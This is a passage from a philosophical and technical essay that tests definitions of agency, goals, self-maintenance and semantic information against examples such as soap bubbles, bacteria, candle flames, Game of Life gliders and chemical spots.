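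In this chain, the noise connects the two cells. Both keep their colours 97% of the time, whereas with independent noise they would do so 0.98², or 96.04%, of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.014 bits, which matches the lowest ι that Biehl reports for the chain. This slight connection is enough to make the two cells an entity, even though neither affects the other.

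Biehl considers four diagnoses and finds none of them unproblematic:

**The definition of action is too weak.** A stronger definition could require the entity's present state to partly determine its next state. This would exclude the noise-driven case, because the two entities start in the same state. Biehl worries that if actions connect one step to the next, we might no longer need a separate notion of an entity. But we would still need to know which cells belong together at a single moment, and this requirement would not determine that.

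**The ι-entities are too loosely connected.** Biehl would find this surprising, since an ι-entity has to pass the test for every possible cut. The 0.014 bits make it less surprising. At least one of the two entities must include the top cell at one step and the bottom cell at another, and Biehl reports much lower values of ι for such entities than for those that follow a single cell. A higher threshold might therefore remove the example from this chain, but it would not remove the bubble, whose halves can easily give 10 bits.

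Biehl could keep his definition and treat the result as merely unintuitive, since integration takes the whole history into account at once and might connect things in ways we do not expect. But he argued that if the surroundings are identical, a difference at the next step must come from the entity or be random. He would therefore have to find a third source for the difference or accept randomness as a kind of action. The shared noise explains how a random event can get into an entity, but the event is still random.

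Requiring an agent to have goals might solve the problem. The random event could still count as a "proto-action", but the entity would not be an agent because noise does not serve a goal. Biehl and Polani themselves see a difficulty with this, since random number generators are useful. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest strategy is to choose at random.

The first diagnosis seems the most promising to me because it identifies what the noise-driven case lacks. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* includes a similar requirement among its five conditions for agency. There must be a definite entity, it must have viable alternatives, and it must be free to take at least two of them. Its "will" must come from a non-random process inside it, and with a different will it might act otherwise in similar circumstances. Definition 76 covers the alternatives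 but not the non-random process.

### Would stricter conditions exclude the bubble?

If we do require the entity's present state to help predict its next one, it matters how we measure that help. For the last cell in the table, knowing only its present colour or only its neighbour's doesn't help us predict its next colour, but the two together determine it completely. Krakauer and colleagues give the same rule, known as XOR, as the standard example of a system and an environment that act jointly.

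A test that ignored the surroundings would therefore reject this cell, although its response to its neighbour depends on its own state. Animals often behave like this, as when a hungry one approaches food that a well-fed one walks past. So it is better to ask how much the entity's state adds once we know the surroundings. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* explains that this version suits cases where the environment drives the agent, while the version that ignores the environment suits the reverse.

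The bubble passes either version, because a film that is thick now will most likely still be thick a moment later. With 16 grades of thickness, as in the earlier example, the film's present grade gives about 3.7 bits of information about the next, whether or not we know the draught. The requirement excludes noise but not the slow thinning of a soap film.

Another option is to require that an action alter the surroundings. Biehl mentions stronger definitions of this kind but does not develop them. The constant cell would fail this requirement, since its colour affects nothing else. But the bubble would meet it, because a heavier bubble falls faster and pushes the air aside differently, and so would any object that can bump into another.

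We could also require the effect to come back to the entity. This is the idea behind *empowerment*, which *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* defines as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor inputs. Channel capacity is the most information that one variable can transmit to another, over all the ways of choosing the first. A bubble probably has a little empowerment, because water that evaporates from its film makes the nearby air more humid, which slows further evaporation. But the calculation assumes that something can choose among the actions, so a positive result does not show that the bubble chooses anything.

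A last possibility is to require a connection between perception and action. Biehl shows that one entity in the noisy chain perceives and acts at the same step, but he uses different alternatives to establish each, and nothing in his definitions connects them. The simplest way to measure a connection is the mutual information between an agent's sensors and its later movements, which *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* describes as a common measure of how complex an agent's behaviour is. But a bubble can score highly on this measure just by going where the air pushes it. In the earlier example, a random draught blows a bubble to one half of a room or the other, so the draught and the bubble's next position share 1 bit, the most that two positions allow.

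## Does having a goal rule out the soap bubble?

A soap bubble goes where the draught pushes it, so its "actions" match its "perceptions" perfectly, but it isn't trying to get anywhere. Biehl expected goal-directedness to supply what the bubble lacks, by connecting an entity's actions and perceptions so that they make sense as a sequence. This is one reason he starts with entities, since we can look for a goal in a series of actions only if we know they all belong to the same thing. But he never defined goal-directedness, and a bubble meets his other conditions, so we can't yet tell whether his definition of an agent excludes it.

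A soap bubble does something that looks very much like pursuing a goal, although the obvious answer is that it has none. It returns to a sphere if a gust dents it, and it becomes a sphere even if a child blows it through a star-shaped wand. So it reaches the shape with the least area for its volume from many starting shapes. A bubble squashed until it is twice as wide as it is high has about 10% more area than a sphere of the same volume, and one stretched until it is twice as long as it is wide has about 8% more. In both cases, the bubble wobbles for a moment and loses the extra area.

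### Two descriptions of the same bubble

We can explain the sphere by the balance between surface tension and the trapped air, or by the result: the film settles where its area is smallest. These turn out to be the same explanation. A sphere of radius r has area A = 4πr² and volume V = 4πr³/3, so as it grows, its area increases with its volume at the rate

dA/dV = 8πr/4πr² = 2/r.

Each of the film's two surfaces has an energy γ per unit of area. Enlarging a bubble of radius r by a small volume dV therefore takes energy 2γ × (2/r) dV, while the excess pressure p of the trapped air does work p dV. At the resting size these are equal, so p = 4γ/r. Balancing the forces between the bubble's two halves gives the same result. Saying that the bubble seeks the least area adds nothing to saying that its pressure and tension balance.

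The film also moves only in directions that reduce its area immediately, so the bubble misses much larger reductions. All the water in a 5 cm bubble with a film one micrometre thick would fit into a droplet 2.5 millimetres across, with about 1/800 of the surface. But the bubble does not burst on its own to form one, because a hole narrower than the film's thickness adds more surface around its rim than it removes. Similarly, two equal bubbles drift past each other even though merging would reduce their total area by about 21%.

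This does not prove that the bubble has no goal. A fly at a closed window also keeps trying the direct route, even with an open door behind it. We need a definition of a goal to say what the fly has and the bubble lacks.

### Recovering from disturbance

Some definitions of goal-directedness use only behaviour. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, take two marks of a goal-directed process from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. Their main example is a dung beetle that rolls a ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle gets back on course after an obstacle turns it around, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

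The bubble has both marks of goal-directedness, because it returns to a sphere after a gust and also becomes a sphere when it starts in the shape of a pancake or a cigar. Babcock and McShea do not discuss bubbles, but they would probably agree that a bubble has a goal, since they count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. They do not count the rock as an agent, though, because their theory treats only some goal-directed things as agents.

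Babcock and McShea think the source of guidance distinguishes agents. A beetle's nerves and muscles do not contain information about which way leads off the pile. That comes from polarised light in the sky, and beetles wearing shields that block their view of it cannot find their way. Babcock and McShea call a larger structure that guides smaller things within it a *field*. The field that guides the rock is gravity, which is outside the rock, whereas an agent's guiding fields are mainly inside it. They compare a swimmer whom a current drags out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Only the second moves because of her own wants, which Babcock and McShea take to be large patterns of activity in her brain that guide smaller centres of motor control.

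This criterion works well for a sinking bubble, because gravity and the draught guide it from outside. It works less well when the bubble becomes round. A patch of film has no information about the shape of the whole bubble. The trapped air presses equally on every patch, pushing out those that curve too little and letting tension pull in those that curve too much. The pressure is therefore a field inside the bubble that guides the bubble's smaller parts, so by this criterion the bubble directs itself.

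Babcock and McShea could object that guidance has to run from the field to the part, whereas the film also affects the pressure. But they accept that the cells of an embryo secrete the substances that guide them, so the film's effect on the pressure can't disqualify the bubble. They could better reply that agency comes in degrees, depending on how many fields are nested inside a thing and how deeply. The bacterium *E. coli* has a layered cell wall around its cytoplasm, a genome within that, and a flagellum that it controls. The bubble has one level of guidance at most, so it would be an agent only to a very small degree. Both have goals, so their agency would differ mainly because of the number of levels.

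In 2020, Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more general definition based on behaviour. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. For the bubble, the target states are the spheres, and the larger set contains every closed shape the film can take without bursting. Flint's examples include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, so the bubble clearly counts as an optimising system.

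He did not claim that every optimising system is an agent, and he suggested some ways in which such systems differ. In some, one part does the optimising and another part is what it works on, like a robot that pushes the ball, but the bubble has no such division. A small change can also give some systems a new target. Biologists have made *E. coli* swim towards new chemicals by altering its receptor proteins, but no small change to a free bubble will make it settle into a cube. However, this difference also separates the bubble from a thermostat, which gets a new target when someone turns the dial.

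If behaviour alone is the test for having a goal, everything that settles into a stable state will pass. Hot coffee cools to room temperature and iced coffee warms to it, so coffee is plastic. If someone reheats the cup, it cools again, so it is also persistent. Yet hardly anyone thinks that coffee has the goal of reaching room temperature.

### Predicting a bubble by its wishes

Perhaps the test is whether it helps to think of a thing as having goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which surveys theories of belief and desire, quotes a criterion that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in 1981: something really is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Dennett called treating things this way the intentional stance.

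How well the intentional stance works for the bubble depends on the alternative. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, compare it with the *physical stance*, which uses the laws that govern a thing's microscopic parts. Nobody can follow every molecule of the trapped air, but assuming that the bubble "wants the least area" predicts its final shape in a second, so the intentional stance is much more useful than the physical stance here.

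The intentional stance loses its advantage if we may also use ordinary physics. From surface tension and air pressure, we can predict the same sphere and, with a few measurements, how fast the bubble will wobble on the way to that shape. We can't predict the wobbling by assuming that the bubble wants a small area. But a child who has never heard of surface tension cannot make this comparison, so for her the intentional stance may still be the best one available.

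In 2018, Laurent Orseau and his colleagues proposed a way to make such comparisons exact. They describe a thing either as a *device*, by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent*, by what it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the observed behaviour. They tried this on objects moving around a small grid.

Suppose we film a bubble and try the same thing. If both descriptions predict the final shape equally well, the film doesn't change the odds between them, which depend on the observer's priors. One common choice is to halve a description's prior probability for every extra bit it takes to write down. If the agent description is three bits shorter, the odds are 8 to 1 in its favour, but in another language it might be three bits longer, which would make the odds 8 to 1 against it.

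More data can outweigh this. If the device description gives each observed swing of the film a probability of 0.9 and the agent description gives it 0.5, then twenty swings favour the device description by (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000 to 1. That would settle the matter if the goal were fixed, but we can change it. If we give the bubble the goal of avoiding sudden changes of speed as well as keeping its area small, the agent description also predicts wobbling.

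### A goal for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any system, we can find a goal that fits it. They describe a system by its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each output after any series of inputs. To attribute a goal to the system, we imagine surroundings that can produce a "success" signal, which the system need not detect. The goal fits if no other policy would have a higher chance of at least one success.

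If a system's inputs fully determine its behaviour, we can always imagine surroundings in which its policy is the only best one, by stipulating that any departure from that policy rules out success. A bubble would then "believe" that it must round off exactly as it does to have any chance of success. If a system's behaviour is partly random, some goal still fits it, but its policy is never the only best one for that goal.

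Requiring the attributed beliefs to develop sensibly as new information comes in does not exclude such readings. McGregor and colleagues show that if a reading fits now, an updated version will fit later. The updating follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes success has not happened yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded, in which case only action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it still needs to succeed by action B. It should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. The bubble's trivial goal also meets this requirement, because after each step the bubble still only has to carry on exactly as it would anyway.

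McGregor and colleagues ask what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent. They don't argue that bubbles are agents, and they leave open whether real agents need something more. They suspect that the silly readings rarely or never help to explain anything, but they don't yet have a way to rank the readings. They also note that their result challenges methods like Orseau's, which try to identify agents by their behaviour.

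One response is to look inside. As *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) explains, related work by the same group assigns beliefs to a system's internal states instead of using only its outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo's 2022 paper belongs to this work, and it comes closest to filling the gap in Biehl's thesis. They use a standard type of decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of:

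- hidden states of the world, which the decision-maker cannot see directly;
- actions, which can affect how the hidden state changes;
- sensor readings, which give some information about the hidden state;
- rewards, which depend on the hidden state and the action.

We interpret a system as solving such a problem by translating each of its internal states m into a belief ψ(m), which gives a probability for every hidden state. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule. The system's output must also be the best action for its current belief. If both conditions hold, Biehl and Virgo call the system together with the problem an agent. The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the beliefs must be consistent but need not be true.

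Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. We read the number as the probability that a hidden state has the value 1. The machine gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. This is the best policy for a decision problem that the mathematician Edward Sondik had solved decades earlier.

That is much more specific than "the bubble wants to be round", but it doesn't seem to exclude the bubble either, at least if we ignore random fluctuations. Let the hidden state be a copy of the bubble's own shape that changes the same way under the same gusts. Let each shape of the bubble stand for the certain belief that the hidden state matches it, and let the reward be 1 if the film moves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. The beliefs then follow Bayes' rule, and every movement is optimal. Biehl and Virgo do not discuss this reading, but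 their two conditions appear to allow it for any system whose inputs determine its next state.

Biehl and Virgo's later definition also can't simply fill the gap that the thesis left. They start with a system that someone has already picked out, with known inputs and outputs, and say that picking it out is a separate problem. The thesis tries to solve that problem, but its entities are patterns whose whole history is fixed. To read a thing as solving a decision problem, we need to know what it would do if it received other inputs, and a single pattern does not include this.

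### Does the bubble have a model of the room?

We might instead require an agent to represent its surroundings, which would be a useful test if bacteria did this and bubbles did not. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby had not really proved this. They prove a different version, under which the bubble has a model too.

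An observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of a system and its environment that count as success. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set* that the system and environment never leave once they enter it. We say that a system in a given state "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, and that the system always "believes" it is meeting its goal.

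To try this on a bubble, suppose a fan gives a puff of air at every second step, and the bubble reacts as follows:

| Bubble now | After a puff | After no puff |
|---|---|---|
| Round | dented | round |
| Dented | burst | round |
| Burst | burst | burst |

Our good set contains every state in which the bubble is intact. A puff dents a round bubble, which recovers during the pause and is round again for the next puff. The combinations "round with a puff coming" and "dented with a pause coming" form a regulating set. By the theorem, the round bubble believes that a puff is coming, and the dented bubble believes that a pause is coming.

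We can also add "round with a pause coming" to the regulating set, since it leads back into the cycle. The round bubble then has no information about what the fan will do next, although neither the bubble nor the fan has changed. We can even choose "burst" as the goal, and a burst bubble is a good regulator of that goal because it stays burst.

Virgo and colleagues would not be troubled by this. They say that the goal belongs to the observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it. The system's dynamics only limit which choices work. They also admit that a model can be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so under the theorem it has beliefs about the door, but it has only one state, so its beliefs never change. A detective is at the other extreme, learning more with every clue. They say that more complicated feedback between a system and its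 surroundings makes the model less trivial, but they do not measure this. The bubble's model is slightly less trivial than the doorstop's, because the bubble's beliefs change with its shape. But unlike the detective, the bubble does nothing to find out about the fan.

Another paper from the group, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), connects this with control theory. It examines results on when a successful controller must contain a model of whatever disturbs it. "Model" here means a simplified copy that changes in step with the original, as the bubble's shape does once it alternates with the fan. Baltieri and colleagues show that we can always interpret such a copy as a Bayesian reasoner, though a simplistic one, because it already expects exactly what happens and so its observations never change its conclusions.

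These results make it harder to use internal models to distinguish agents from other things. If any system that regulates something has a model, then asking whether the bubble has one adds nothing to asking whether it regulates something, and that depends on the goal we choose for it. Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to avoid relying on an observer's choice. We could study every possible goal and boundary at once, or score them to see which are best. We could also argue on biological grounds that some goals matter more, above all a living thing's own survival.

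### What if rounding off made the area larger?

The remaining approach is to change a system's circumstances and see how it responds. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and that would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

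To test the bubble this way, we have to change what rounding off does to its area. Suppose a machine blows 31% more air into the bubble through a thin tube whenever a dent disappears. A wire frame would not be a fair test, because it would pull on the film directly. With the added air, the bubble's area ends up about 20% larger than that of the sphere it would otherwise have become. If the bubble were trying to keep its area small, it would do better to stay dented. But it will round off every time, because the film responds to the forces on it now and retains no trace of what happened to its area before.

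*E. coli* does better on a similar test. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the sugar concentration over the last second or so with that over the few seconds before. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble, so it gradually moves towards the sugar. If the sugar is to the north and a machine dilutes the liquid around the bacterium whenever it swims north, its northward runs will get shorter and it will stop making progress in that direction.

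This suggests a real difference, which is that the bacterium registers the result of what it has just done and the bubble doesn't. But the answer changes if we change a different consequence:

| Behaviour | What we change | Does the behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| A bubble rounds off | its area now grows as a result | no |
| A bacterium swims north | the concentration now falls as a result | yes |
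| A bacterium climbs towards sugar | the sugar is now poisonous, but tastes the same to its receptors | no |
| Bacteria climb towards sugar over many generations | the same | yes, if mutants that ignore the sugar take over |

So an individual bacterium may have the goal of finding higher concentrations of a substance but not the goal of finding food. Real *E. coli* swim towards some substances they cannot digest.

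Even the second row is open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system's policy changes, and the bacterium always follows the same rule, which is to keep going while the concentration rises. On this stricter reading, it fails along with the bubble. It passes only if we include the evolution that produced the rule, since a different rule would have evolved if rising concentrations had usually meant poison. Biehl and Virgo point out that Kenton's definition does depend on how a system came into being, whereas their own depends only on the system as it is.

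Considering a thing's origins when deciding whether it has a goal separates the bacterium from an ordinary bubble, because bubbles do not pass on successful variations to later bubbles. But thermostats would then count as having goals too. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, but an engineer who knew about the change would have wired the thermostat differently. Bubbles could also qualify if a toy company adjusted its soap mixture until they lasted longer, though it seems more natural to say that the goal is the company's.

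The result also depends on which variable we treat as the consequence. The bubble failed because we chose its area. If we choose the forces on the film instead, and push a dent strongly inwards whenever it starts to fill out, the film will reverse direction. By that standard the film adapts to the effects of its own movement, but so does anything that yields to a push.

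## Does maintaining itself make a thing an agent?

We could say a burst bubble had the goal of being burst, because nothing about the bubble favours one goal over another. Some philosophers and biologists think living things are different. A bacterium that stops feeding and repairing itself soon ceases to exist, so its existence depends on what it does. On this view, it has the goal of continuing to exist, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that for metabolism, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A thermostat has no such goal, because it continues to exist however cold the room gets.

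### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues give three conditions that an agent must meet:

- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to do so.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It must be a source of activity, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity.** Its activity must answer to a norm that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail.

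They argue that if an observer had to draw an agent's boundary, someone else would have to draw the observer's, and so on without end. So they require a network of processes in which each process depends on another, enables another, and would run down if isolated.

Asymmetry is harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Physically, the influence always runs both ways, since the system's state S and the environment's state E each change at a rate that depends on both. But someone who dives off a cliff also uses their muscles to change a parameter p of this interaction, by replacing solid ground with free fall. We can't instead require an agent to supply the energy for its actions, because the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird. Statistical measures of influence don't help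 much either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it behave alike except for a split second.

Something can meet some of the three conditions without meeting them all. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person but don't serve any of their norms. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

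A soap bubble maintains itself in a limited sense, because its film and trapped air keep each other in place. But this is a balance of forces, not a network of processes, and nothing in the bubble replaces the water that evaporates. Barandiaran and colleagues do not consider a force that holds parts together, as in an atomic nucleus, enough to make something an agent. The bubble does change its interaction with the room when its film drains and bursts, but this happens only once, and an agent has to make such changes repeatedly.

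The cells in a severed human arm stay alive for some hours. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) holds that only cells can express minimal agency, so on that view the arm might be a collection of dying agents. But the arm as a whole does nothing to keep its cells alive. An attached arm is like the kitten, because it receives warmth and oxygen from the rest of the body.

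### Parts that produce one another

The individuality condition draws on *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce the components that keep the network going. In a living cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane that keeps them together. The chemist Luisi explains that a cell can stay the same while its contents change because it regenerates from within whatever its metabolism uses up.

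In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer treats the glider as a simple model of a system that maintains itself. The states of its cells determine one another's next states, so the glider keeps rebuilding itself as it moves. He counts the surrounding layer of white cells as part of the glider because the black cells change correctly only if those cells are white.

Beer then tested every disturbance that the glider's immediate surroundings can cause. Each of the 24 cells around it can be black or white, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) arrangements. A glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket. The wedge survives 72,440 of these arrangements and the rocket 22,496, less than half a percent in either case. If nothing else is on the grid, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 cases still contain the glider after a second step, and 2,241 after more than ten.

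Beer concludes that a glider's organisation divides its surroundings into "good" and "bad" for the glider, although the rules of the Game of Life contain no such categories. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derive the limits of the glider's survival from the network itself, with its 352 processes and 5,912 links. They admit that these limits still depend partly on what an observer counts as survival. They count a glider as dead after any disruption, but the limits change if a glider that re-forms immediately counts as surviving.

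The same reasoning seems to apply to a "block", a motionless square of four black cells that does even less than a glider. Each cell has three black neighbours, so it stays black and helps keep the other three black. No white cell next to the block has exactly three black neighbours, so the border stays white. The block therefore rebuilds itself at every step in the same sense as a glider does, although nothing about it changes. If that is self-production, then self-production does not require anything we would call behaviour.

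### A membrane that makes more membrane

In 1994, Luisi's group reported making something similar in the laboratory with vesicles, tiny closed membranes that form when fatty acids such as oleic acid are in water. The researchers added oleic anhydride, an oily substance that water splits into oleic acid. The vesicles took it up and turned it into more membrane. The added membrane sped up the reaction, and the number of vesicles increased.

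Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compare a vesicle of this kind with a micro-organism. Both take in material and build themselves from it, a process Bitbol and Luisi call assimilation. They conclude that self-production is necessary for life but not sufficient, because life also requires accommodation, which corresponds to biological adaptation.

For Bourgine (2010), a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, like the vesicle, or cognitive without being autopoietic. He and John Stewart define a system as cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within the limits of its viability. A robot that returns to its charger before its battery runs out might meet this definition without being autopoietic, since it does not make its own parts.

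Damiano and Luisi do not accept this separation. In *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, they describe self-production as already "a process of cognitive coupling with the environment". Whether the vesicle is a counterexample then depends on whether we count what it does as self-production in the full sense.

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo raised a related objection: autopoiesis only distinguishes survival from disintegration, whereas organisms can do better or worse while they survive. He proposed adding *adaptivity*, a system's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Beer replies that a glider's present state affects which disturbances it can survive next, so autopoiesis already implies degrees of better and worse. This is true, since the wedge survives about three times as many disturbances as the rocket. But being in a safer state is different from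 doing something to reach it, and an undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes regardless of which is safer.

### Flames and hurricanes

A soap bubble becomes round by settling into an equilibrium. Barandiaran contrasts goals with equilibria, and an organism at equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. A living organism needs a constant supply of energy, but so do some nonliving things.

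The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick, turns to vapour and burns. Burning releases more heat, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. A candle that burns 6 grams of wax an hour releases about 75 watts, whereas a bubble needs no power to stay round. The rising gas is not essential, though. Candles on the Mir space station burned in weightlessness, where hot gas does not rise, because oxygen reached them by diffusion. Their flames were small and blue, and some lasted tens of minutes.

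Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish three kinds of fragility. Roughly, a whole can fall apart (systemic), its processes can stop when they lack one another's support (processual), and it can run out of energy (thermodynamic). A bubble is fragile mainly because it can fall apart. A flame is fragile in all three ways and also appears to meet the individuality condition, since each of its main processes depends on another and enables another.

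A hurricane helps to maintain itself. Warm seawater evaporates, the vapour condenses higher up and releases heat, the air rises, and more air rushes in across the sea. This wind speeds up evaporation. A hurricane soon weakens over land or cold water.

A hurricane even contributes to its own movement. Surrounding winds do most of the steering, but its circulation also makes it drift westwards and towards the nearer pole at a metre or two per second, because the effect of the Earth's rotation varies with latitude. This drift usually takes it towards colder water. The hurricane also stirs up cold water from below, which weakens it if it moves slowly. So it is a source of activity, but much of that activity shortens its life. A flame doesn't compensate for threats either. It shrinks and goes out when oxygen runs low.

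### Droplets that swim and spots that feed

In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and his colleagues made oil droplets that swim. They dissolved oleic anhydride, the substance that fed Luisi's vesicles, in the oil and put a droplet into alkaline water. The anhydride reacted with the water at the droplet's surface and made the water nearby less alkaline. Small asymmetries in this reaction set off flows inside the droplet, which carried fresh anhydride to the surface and moved the droplet. The droplet moved away from its waste, and when the researchers made the water more alkaline on one side, it moved towards that side.

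A droplet's movement comes largely from inside, so it meets the asymmetry condition better than a bubble does. But surface tension holds the oil together whether or not the droplet moves. Swimming into fresh water prolongs the reaction, which uses up the fuel, but it doesn't help produce more of the droplet.

Nathaniel Virgo, in his 2011 thesis, and Tom Froese, Virgo and Takashi Ikegami, in papers of 2011 and 2014, studied a case that is harder to dismiss. They simulated *reaction–diffusion* systems, in which chemicals react and spread out. In one standard model, a substance B turns food A into more of itself and also decays. With concentrations a and b, suitable units and a decay rate k, the amount of B at any point changes at the rate

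ab² − kb + the effect of diffusion.

Under the right conditions, B forms spots that persist by consuming the food that diffuses into them. Real chemicals can form such spots too, and in 1994 chemists in Texas reported some that grew and divided.

A spot can die. The first two terms equal b(ab − k), so B grows only where ab is greater than k. Since a is at most 1 in these units, diluting a spot until b is below k everywhere makes B decay faster than it grows at every point. Diffusion can't reverse this because it only spreads B out, and adding food later won't bring the spot back.

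Froese and colleagues also added a substance that feeds on B. This substance can form a tail behind a spot, and the spot then moves away from its tail into fresh food. Even a spot without a tail should drift towards food, because B grows faster on the richer side.

Barandiaran and colleagues assess only the bacterium in the following table, so the other verdicts are inferences from their conditions:

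| Thing | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap bubble | no | hardly | no |
| Severed human arm | no | no | no |
| Candle flame | yes, on a loose reading | partly | it can go out, but does not compensate |
| Hurricane | yes, on a loose reading | partly | its drift usually shortens its life |
| Swimming oil droplet | no | yes | its movement sustains the reaction, not the droplet |
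| Moving spot | yes | yes | arguably, since moving brings it food |
| Bacterium swimming to food | yes | yes | yes |

The spot is the hardest entry to classify. It produces the substance it consists of, it can die, and its movement helps it survive. Either it is a very simple agent or the conditions for agency must be stricter.

### How an organism differs from a flame

The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio and their colleagues propose a stricter test, based on how many things in a system maintain one another. They call something a *constraint* if it channels a process without being used up while the process runs. An artery channels blood, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to renew them. A system has *closure of constraints* if each constraint in a set depends on another in the set for its renewal and helps to renew another. For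 example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply oxygen to the heart.

On their view, a flame is a single large structure that helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, but it does not contain several constraints that maintain one another. The wick channels the wax, but the flame burns the wick instead of renewing it. The cycle of sea, cloud, rain and river also lacks such constraints. Each stage turns into the next, so it is a cycle of processes.

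Closure also seems to exclude the spot with a tail. The tail depends on the spot for food, but a spot can survive without a tail. The vesicle is a less clear case because its membrane both holds it together and speeds up the formation of more membrane. Still, a single structure does both jobs.

Soto and Sonnenschein add that organisms come only from other organisms, while flames appear spontaneously. But small amounts of B always decay in the model, so a new spot has to come from an existing one or from someone who adds enough B to start one. By this test, spots would resemble organisms more than flames do.

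Closure may explain what makes something an organism, but it doesn't explain when an organism acts. When water passes through a cell by osmosis, the cell keeps its closure but does nothing. Soto and Sonnenschein accept that self-maintenance is not enough for agency. They hold that an agent must also affect its surroundings for its own benefit, anticipate outcomes and choose among options. They deny agency to ecosystems, although these contain agents, and to viruses, which cannot act without a host cell.

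### What a thing's information is worth to it

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure part of what closure leaves out. They start with the mutual information between a system and its surroundings, and ask how much of it the system needs in order to persist. To find out, we scramble the connection. We keep the same systems and the same surroundings but pair them at random, so that the joint probability p(x, y) becomes p(x)p(y). The value of the information is

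ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V measures how well the system persists. Information that makes a difference to persistence is *semantic information*.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by how low a system's entropy stays, since the molecules of a dead cell can be in far more arrangements than those of a living one. The following invented examples use the chance of survival instead:

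| Thing | Connection with its surroundings | Bits | Survival | Survival after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble in a room | it is in the half to which the draught blew it | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Foraging cell | it heads for the side with the sugar nine times in ten | 0.53 | 90% | 50% |
| Bubble in a garden | it is in the half without thorns | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Candle flame | it is at the only candle among 1,024 places | 10 | 100% | 0.1% |

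The first two rows show the result we hoped for. The bubble's position carries more information about the draught than the cell's heading does about the sugar, but only the cell is worse off when we scramble that information.

The garden bubble does badly after scrambling because we looked only at survivors. The bubbles that drifted onto thorns have already burst, so the rest are all in the safe half. The flame does even worse because it goes out without a candle. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that having a lot of semantic information might be a sign of agency, but by this measure the flame has far more than the cell.

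They also define a version for information that a system acquires over time. This excludes the garden bubble, because the thorns' only effect on it is to burst it, and the flame, because it gets no new information about where the candle is. The cell qualifies because it keeps sampling the liquid. In 2023, Damian Sowinski and his colleagues tried this on simulated foragers by adding noise to their sensors. A little noise barely shortened the foragers' lives, so they had been picking up more information than they needed. Beyond a threshold, though, their life expectancy fell sharply.

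But a grass fire also acquires information about its fuel and depends on that information to keep burning. It spreads to whichever side has dry grass, and if we scrambled this connection so that it spread regardless of where the dry grass was, it would soon go out. If a grass fire is not an agent, then self-maintenance with the help of information is not enough for agency.

### Does survival give anything a goal?

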